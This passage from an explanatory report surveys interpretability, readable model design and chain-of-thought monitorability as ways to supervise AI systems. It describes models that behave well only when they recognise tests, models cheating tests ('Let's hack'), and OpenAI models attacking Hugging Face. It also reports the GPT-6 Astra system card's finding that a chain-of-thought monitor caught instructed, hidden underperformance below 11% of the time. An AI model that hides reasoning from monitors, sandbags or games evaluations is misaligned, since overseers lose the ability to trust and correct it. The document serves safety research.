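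Sometimes the readout contained "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing those patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. This is probably the most useful finding for a supervisor, because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. The answers alone won't reveal the problem.

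The basic version of the lens can only produce single entries from the model's vocabulary, so it misses concepts that take several entries. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. In the suppression experiments, complex reasoning seemed to depend on the J-space, which gives some reason to expect that an elaborate deception would pass through it. But a thoroughly learned habit, such as marking down applicants with foreign birthplaces, might not pass through it.

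### Finding a fault and ruling one out

An investigator who finds "secretly" in a readout, confirms it by intervention and sees the malicious code has found a fault, even if the other 99% of the model remains unexplained. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the tool may have missed a fault.

The work on poetry illustrates the difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model began the next line. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

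The value of a clean result depends on how often the tool catches real faults. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool catches 60% of faults, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If it catches 99%, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Only the second result comes close to certifying the model, and only if someone has established that the tool catches 99% of faults.

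Researchers can estimate that rate by planting faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model and several others had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and planted faults may be easier to detect than those that arise in ordinary training. A good record on planted faults is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish the rate a supervisor would need to know.

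### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Amodei's essay made the optimistic case in April 2025. He argued that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would behave well when questioned, so people need to look inside the model. He compared the aim to a medical scan that finds most problems, including ones nobody was looking for. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious. He expected a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, and worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

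Meanwhile, a team at Google DeepMind had become more doubtful about sparse autoencoders. In early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these could help with a practical task, detecting users' harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. They compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. They trained both on harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on new requests, including some that used unfamiliar tricks to get around the model's safeguards.

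The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. No single autoencoder feature could separate the training examples. About twenty together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar tricks. A probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

The sparse autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues notice irrelevant formatting differences in their data, such as requests ending in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler tools. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing other groups' weak results as well as their own.

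Their experiment doesn't quite test the hope that Amodei describes. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find problems that someone has already thought of, whereas autoencoders were supposed to find other problems too. It is still a bad sign that the autoencoders handled harmful intent so poorly, because a method that fails to capture an important concept people can name is unlikely to be reliable for concepts they can't.

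Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Amodei's essay in May 2025. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, accepts that tests of behaviour are deeply flawed but argues that interpretability has equally basic problems. The tools miss things, and there is no answer key to show how much. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd special-case rules beside their tidier mechanisms. And he doubts that anyone could show that a model contains no deceptive circuit. He supports interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. (He also corrected his post to acknowledge that Amodei had not called it the only reliable path.)

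One reader answered in the discussion below the post that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. They would leave out any deception hidden in the rest without having to prove that the rest was harmless. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounts for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it addresses. Another objection was that the exact activation values could carry information nobody has labelled.

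Ameisen and colleagues have in effect tried a first version of this proposal, because their replacement model without corrections runs only on the features they extracted. It matched a small model's top prediction half of the time on words chosen to exclude the easy ones, and people didn't understand all of its millions of features. The proposal would avoid having to prove a negative, but it would require a nearly complete explanation of the model. For a general language model, that explanation almost certainly can't be short, so machines would have to read most of it.

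By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where researchers can measure progress on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced the change, recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or fitting a probe. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity had worked better than more complex methods. The interviewer Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

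Those who want to continue reverse engineering models object that useful applications are a poor guide to basic research. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. The Jacobian lens gives this objection some support, because it came out of a study of how models organise their internal activity and proved useful for detecting when a model recognises a test. But it also fits the pragmatic view, since it is a fairly simple tool that gives partial answers and leaves most of the model unexplained.

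Even if Anthropic meets its 2027 goal, a method that reliably detects most problems will miss some, and a developer will have to decide whether to release a model without knowing which problems it missed. Amodei expects to use such scans alongside other ways of testing and training models, as doctors use a scan to guide treatment. His position on this is closer to Nanda's than the titles of their essays suggest, and they disagree mainly about how much developers will eventually be able to rely on these scans.

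## Building models that people can read

Developers can build a model that people can read from the start, instead of searching an opaque one for faults. The usual objection is that such a model performs worse. Comparisons that test this objection give very different results for models that assess loan forms and for language models.

### The case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to opaque ones. Rudin, a computer scientist who has worked on criminal justice, healthcare, credit and electricity networks, writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes task that needs a complete black box.

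Rudin's main complaint is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. Even an explanation that matches well can mislead people about what the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a weighted sum to the scores of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be a weighted sum, and that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so race could help predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

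Cynthia Rudin argues that people can't trust explanations of black-box models, or the models themselves. This goes too far, because a bank can check an explanation of one applicant's result by changing the application and running the model again. Her practical objections are harder to answer. COMPAS, which courts use to predict reoffending, relies on more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current offence is, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to allow for that.

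Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She means this mainly for structured data, where each input already has a meaning, as on a loan form. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more from understanding the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. This benefit doesn't require deploying the readable model, however, because a team could use it to clean the data and then train an opaque model on the result.

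She proposes that the law forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only make firms report how well readable models do on the same task.

### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. A program called CORELS found this one in data from Broward County, Florida:

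- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. This kind of search is very hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best possible list for these data in under a minute.

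A sparse scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. One that Rudin describes estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for any arrest under a local ordinance, and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. The total determines the risk:

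| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 22 with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for the two arrests, one for the ordinance and one for his age. His score is 3, and his risk is 88.1%. At 25 he would have scored 2, for a risk of 73.1%. He can check the score himself and dispute any item that is wrong.

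Generalised additive models are more flexible. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) defines them as models that add up one function per input, so a bank could draw one curve for debt, another for income and so on. The two debt models that SHAP couldn't tell apart are additive models with a single curve each. The curves would show that paying off 10,000 helps under one model and hurts under the other. But separate curves can't express that debt matters more when income is low. The designer has to add a joint term for that pair, and there are 190 possible pairs among twenty inputs.

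### Recidivism and credit

On the Broward County data, the three-rule list and COMPAS correctly predict about the same share of the arrests that happen, and wrongly predict arrest for about the same share of the people who are not arrested. The list uses only age, sex and prior offences.

The comparison with COMPAS is a weaker test of the trade-off than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque because it is secret, not because it is complicated. A tie shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. Rudin relies for that claim on two earlier studies, in which standard machine learning and readable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

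In the credit comparison, readable models faced stronger black boxes. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest and told entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well on FICO's data. Her team entered an additive model instead of a black box and won one of the prizes. This is direct evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability in credit scoring, though it comes from a single dataset and from a participant in the contest.

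### Why a simple accurate model may exist

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such ties. The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases in which many different models are about equally accurate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) builds on his idea. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class *F* whose loss is within ε of the best:

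{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f, and f* is the best model in the class. If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose ratio of debt to income exceeds some cut-off. Applicants' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and exactly those with ratios above 0.47 default. The model class contains every possible cut-off, and the simple models are those whose cut-offs are multiples of 0.1. If the bank tolerates one extra error per hundred applicants, it can use any cut-off from 0.46 to 0.48. That range contains no multiple of 0.1, so no simple model is accurate enough.

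Now suppose that luck reverses the outcome for 40% of applicants. The best cut-off is still 0.47, but it is wrong 40% of the time. Moving it to 0.50 changes the decision for 3% of applicants. The bank's error rate for them rises from 40% to 60%, so the overall error rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. With the same tolerance, every cut-off from 0.42 to 0.52 is acceptable, including "half of income", which is easy to remember.

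*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives general conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model: the set includes every model within some distance of a central one, and every complex model has a simple one within that distance. If several regions of that size fit in the set without overlapping, it contains at least that many simple models.

According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise can also lead to simple models because it makes the measured loss vary more, and analysts compensate by choosing a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in a simpler class are good, because enlarging a class adds bad models exponentially faster than good ones. For ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, the paper proves directly that noise in the inputs increases this fraction.

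The argument gives reason to expect a simple, accurate model only where outcomes are noisy and simple models can approximate complex ones well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a contrasting case, in which a complicated function determines every label without noise. A large store of birthdates is like this, and the information bound on short explanations means that no short model can get them all right.

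How noisy lending looks also depends on what the bank knows. If the bank added each applicant's bank statements to the twenty facts on the form, defaults would seem less random. The Rashomon set could then shrink, and a readable model that used to be as accurate as a black box might become less accurate than the black box.

### Newer comparisons on tables

Other studies of tabular data have found small gaps in accuracy or none. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque combinations of many models were only slightly more accurate than readable models. A study of real policy decisions found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It also found that readable models weren't inherently easier to explain, so a model's form doesn't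 guarantee that users will understand it.

*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tables that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable. The network beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset. On two datasets it also matched all the black boxes in the main comparison, including XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. This suggests that the older readable models missed patterns in the data. The new model captures some of them, but its readers must rely on learned features, which are harder to check than a condition such as "more than three prior offences".

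*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Boosted additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities. Methods that look for the sparsest model took much longer to train. The extra time probably matters little to a bank, which trains a model occasionally and uses it on thousands of applicants.

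### Named concepts and what leaks past them

Pixels and word fragments don't have useful meanings of their own, so a short rule about them wouldn't help. A concept bottleneck model adds a readable step between the input and the answer. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, one part of the model predicts named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might first estimate "red breast" and "hooked beak" and then add up points for each species. If it wrongly predicts a hooked beak, a person can correct that entry and see whether the answer changes.

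The problem is that the first part of the model usually passes on probabilities, which can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an example in which the model must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even using only two concepts. Suppose each concept marks one particular digit, one of them odd and one even. If the first part passed on only correct yes-or-no answers, the model could classify those two digits correctly but would do no better than chance on the other eight, so it would be right about 60% of the time. With probabilities, the model can be highly accurate even though the concepts are uninformative. An 8 looks slightly more like a 3 than a 1 does, so it can receive a slightly higher probability of being a 3, and the second part can learn to use such differences.

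*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of leakage. The value for "red breast" might also contain information about the shape of the beak, or more information about the species than the colour of the breast could provide. Designers sometimes also add a direct route around the concepts, through which any useful information can pass.

Checking that the concepts are accurate won't expose this, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a separate test. Researchers take the few concepts least related to the answer. They train one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true labels for those concepts, and another to predict it from the model's predicted values. If the second does better, the predicted values must contain information beyond the concepts.

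Rounding every concept to yes or no limits the information that can pass through, but then the model can use only what the chosen concepts express. A popular alternative regains accuracy by replacing each concept's single number with a list of numbers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that these lists tend to leak more. A concept model that matches a black box's accuracy is therefore evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability only if someone has also measured its leakage.

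Rudin offers another design for images. A "this looks like that" network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But an ordinary deep network still calculates the similarities, so a reader can see which sparrow the head was matched to but not why the two scored as similar.

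### A language model with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inner calculation itself readable. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

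To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well with everything outside it held at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the type to the place where the string ends. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, as did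 ordinary models of similar ability.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues expect that better software would help but that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large language models have billions.

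Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its readability, as the superposition account would predict. For harder tasks, though, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

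Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, and don't propose replacing the most capable models with them. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

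### Concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report a much cheaper approach. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It has a concept module between its main network and the final step that scores possible words. The module splits the network's activity, h, into three parts:

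h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The final step is a weighted sum, so each word's score splits exactly into contributions from the same three parts. The known concepts come from a library of over 33,000 that the company compiled by labelling its training text. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts on its own, and these have no names.

This exactness covers only the last step. An ordinary network still determines which concepts are active, and the module doesn't show how. Information can also bypass the named concepts through the unknown concepts and the remainder. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. They report that the concepts account for about 88% of the score, but that figure includes the unknown concepts, so the share from named ones must be lower.

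Naming a concept in a network doesn't guarantee control over it. At the end of the main training run, adding a concept's direction to the network's activity failed to activate about a third of the tested concepts. Extra training improved the model's response to these additions.

To measure how the module affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, over a roughly 1,000-fold range of compute. They conclude that it raises loss by a small amount that stays fixed with scale. In their fits, loss falls with compute C roughly as C^−0.060 for ordinary left-to-right models and C^−0.070 for those with concepts. Taken literally, this means the concept models catch up as compute increases. But the smallest concept models include the same large library as the others, so the module makes up 89% of the model at 10 million parameters, compared with 4% at 8 billion. Madsen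 and colleagues say this probably makes the slope look steeper than it is, so the slope is also a poor guide to the gap in large models.

At full size, they compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models, most of which had far more training. These are the average scores on two different sets of tests:

| Model | Seven tests, before instruction training | Six tests, after instruction training |
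|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling's score is 11% below the average of the other models. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because the others used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training, Steerling's score is 26% below the average. It is unclear whether the concept module causes these gaps, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Measuring the module's effect on performance at this scale would require comparing Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute.

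### Measured gaps and assumed ones

For tables with meaningful columns, the accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes depends on the dataset and is often small. People often present the trade-off as a smooth curve, with rule lists at the readable end and neural networks at the accurate end. Rudin traces one such picture to a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The picture had no units on its axes and no data behind it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, still describes the opposition between accuracy and interpretability as a general tendency, but measurements on such tables don't support a rule this general. A bank that claims to need a black box should therefore measure the gap on its own loans.

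Researchers have measured how much performance small language models lose with weight sparsity and how much somewhat larger ones lose with a concept module. Weight sparsity produces small circuits that a person can follow from input to output, while a concept module makes only the final step readable.

Nobody has measured either gap at the scale of today's most capable models. Gao and colleagues infer from how chips work that sparse models will remain far too expensive. Madsen and colleagues calculate that their module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, but this forecasts only its size, and a small module could still greatly reduce performance.

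### A tree with 4,096 leaves

Suppose the bank finds that the most accurate readable model for its loans is a decision tree with 4,096 possible endings, or leaves. If the tree is balanced, each applicant answers 12 yes-or-no questions. That is more than the seven or so items that people can keep in mind at once, but a clerk can follow the path on paper and show it to the applicant. The entire tree has 4,095 questions, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind.

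The tree may not need to be this large. Rudin points out that older methods, which add one condition at a time, might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Even a tree that has to be this large is much easier to search than a neural network. A program can find out whether birthplace alone ever changes a decision by comparing every pair of leaves with different outcomes and checking whether one applicant could reach both by changing only her birthplace. There are at most about 8.4 million pairs, which a computer can check in seconds. No known method can answer this question as quickly for every neural network.

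Large language models that follow the designs above would lose more readability than the tree does. Steerling-8B uses at most 160 concepts for each fragment of text, up to 128 of which people have not named. An answer of 300 fragments could involve 48,000 contributions. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, which machines might have to interpret, and they accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. A regulator who requires an inherently interpretable model should therefore also say how large it may be, or which questions its owner must be able to answer by searching it.

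## The model's written reasoning as evidence

The most capable language models already write out intermediate steps in readable text before they answer a hard question. This text, known as a chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. If it shows how a model arrived at its answer, a supervisor can learn a lot about the model without being able to read its weights.

### Text as working memory

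While a standard language model is choosing the next fragment of text, information can only move forward through its layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down, which makes it part of the input for choosing the next fragment. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and each step needs the result of the step before. A chain of more than 100 steps then has to pass through the text at least once, and a chain of 1,000 steps at least nine times.

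*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies and research institutes, concludes that on hard enough tasks a model must use its chain of thought as working memory, much as a person writes down intermediate results in long division. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. But models first learn language from human writing, and so far they mostly use words in the usual way.

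Training gives another reason to take the written reasoning seriously. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and the standard method doesn't grade the steps in between, so there is less pressure on the reasoning to look good than on the answer. Models that cheated in tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a policy expert told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*) that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

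Models also write out their reasoning on tasks they could do without it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this habit from needing to write in order to complete a task. A monitor can catch misbehaviour that a model mentions out of habit. But on an easy task, written reasoning that shows no misbehaviour is weak evidence that there was none, because the model could have done the harmful part without writing anything.

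### Hints that go unmentioned

Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess an application, and the file includes a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model might refuse the application because of the note, then write a paragraph about the applicant's debt. Even if everything in that paragraph were true, it would not be a faithful explanation, because it would leave out the reason for the refusal.

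In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 model did so in 39%.

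*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on R1 and got 74.8%. It suggests that its figure is higher because its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement, and DeepSeek's model may have changed in the meantime. The gap is so large that neither figure is a good guide to how faithful R1 is in general. Even at 74.8%, R1 didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers it influenced. Reasoning models do seem better than ordinary language models in this respect, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such cues significantly more often.

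Following a hint takes no working memory, so these experiments mostly measure habit. They provide little evidence about whether a model could hide a plan that takes hundreds of steps to work out. This should not much reassure the bank, because a manager's note or a foreign birthplace can sway a decision without long reasoning.

### Predicting behaviour from the text

Checking whether a chain of thought is faithful is hard because nobody has a full account of the model's computation to compare it with. Many researchers therefore measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. A text can be monitorable without faithfully describing the whole decision. If the loan model gave a muddled account of the applicant's debt but also wrote "the manager wants a refusal", a reader would still detect the improper influence.

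OpenAI published a suite of monitorability tests in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of its datasets and the code for scoring them. In each test a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did. There are three types of test:

- Intervention: researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
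- Process: the problem has only a few known solutions, such as a physics question that requires certain theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property: the monitor predicts some property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

For the outcome tests, the score is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. On these tests, monitors that read the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors that see only the model's actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

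*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that is easier to apply. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). Several leading models scored highly, but a justification written after the fact could also score highly, since a reader could follow it and reach the same answer. Emmons and colleagues say their measure doesn't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

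### How developers can lose it

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently train and build models. If developers reward chains of thought for being short, polite or well argued, models may learn to write reasoning that looks right but reflects their decisions less well. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training, because it might also make models reason more safely.

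The pressure can also be indirect. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, it may affect their ratings, and training will then reward reasoning that raters like. Hiding the reasoning from raters doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change both. With enough training that rewards only correct answers, a model's reasoning may drift away from readable English, since nothing rewards it for staying readable.

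The position paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training, or accept a small fall in return for much better behaviour. The paper makes no recommendation on showing chains of thought to users. Users who saw them could report problems, but a company might then train the model to keep embarrassing text out of them.

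Inc. Russia, citing OpenAI's research, reports that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the stronger one.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The argument from working memory holds only if results have to pass through the text. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can carry results forward without writing them down. It runs one block of layers repeatedly before it writes the next fragment of text, and each pass gives the next a vector (a list of numbers) instead of words. The number of passes varied at random during training, so users can choose how many to run.

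More passes improved the model's performance, but scores on simple science questions levelled off after fewer passes than scores on mathematical word problems. The model could compete with other open models that had more parameters and more training data.

If the 100-layer model in the earlier example ran all its layers twice before writing each fragment, a chain of 1,000 steps would need to pass through the text only four times instead of nine. If it ran them ten times, the chain wouldn't need to pass through the text at all.

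Hidden vectors may also allow a different kind of reasoning. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), a single vector could represent several possible next steps, so the model could explore them side by side. A model that writes out its chain of thought tends to commit to one step at a time.

A new architecture doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemma that refines whole stretches of text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. This version was about as monitorable as the corresponding standard Gemma, even though its chains of thought were shorter.

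### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models are poor at following instructions about their own chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. This low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models in the study succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning lowered the rate by more than a factor of ten.

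Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for its new flagship model. The card includes tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of similar length that followed an instruction about their form (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
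| Chains of thought that followed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor of the chain of thought caught, when OpenAI told the model to hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. Controllability is also only an indirect sign of trouble. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test.

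Most of the fall in monitorability came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. At longer lengths, the gap with Sol mostly closed. It remained in a few tests where something the researchers had added changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a seemingly independent reason in its chain of thought. The hint experiments found the same failure.

Other results support the view that models still need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to solve maths problems secretly while working on something else, and chose problems that Astra needed written reasoning to solve. A monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions detected this every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that don't need a chain of thought. If AISI's estimate is even roughly right, though, the range of such tasks has grown a great deal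 in one generation of models.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because Astra did better than Sol on tests of respecting safety and security limits. The company regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, checking actions as well as reasoning, and is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity. It says it won't accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

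This means relying heavily on the behaviour tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Monitoring actions cannot fill every gap either. OpenAI says it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed, since deliberate failure can look just like a lack of ability.

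### The dispute over causes

According to Kahn, The Information reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, the method of running layers repeatedly. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors on the position paper, replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, in Understanding AI, quotes him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

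The system card says OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that the company put no significant direct pressure on how the reasoning looked. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

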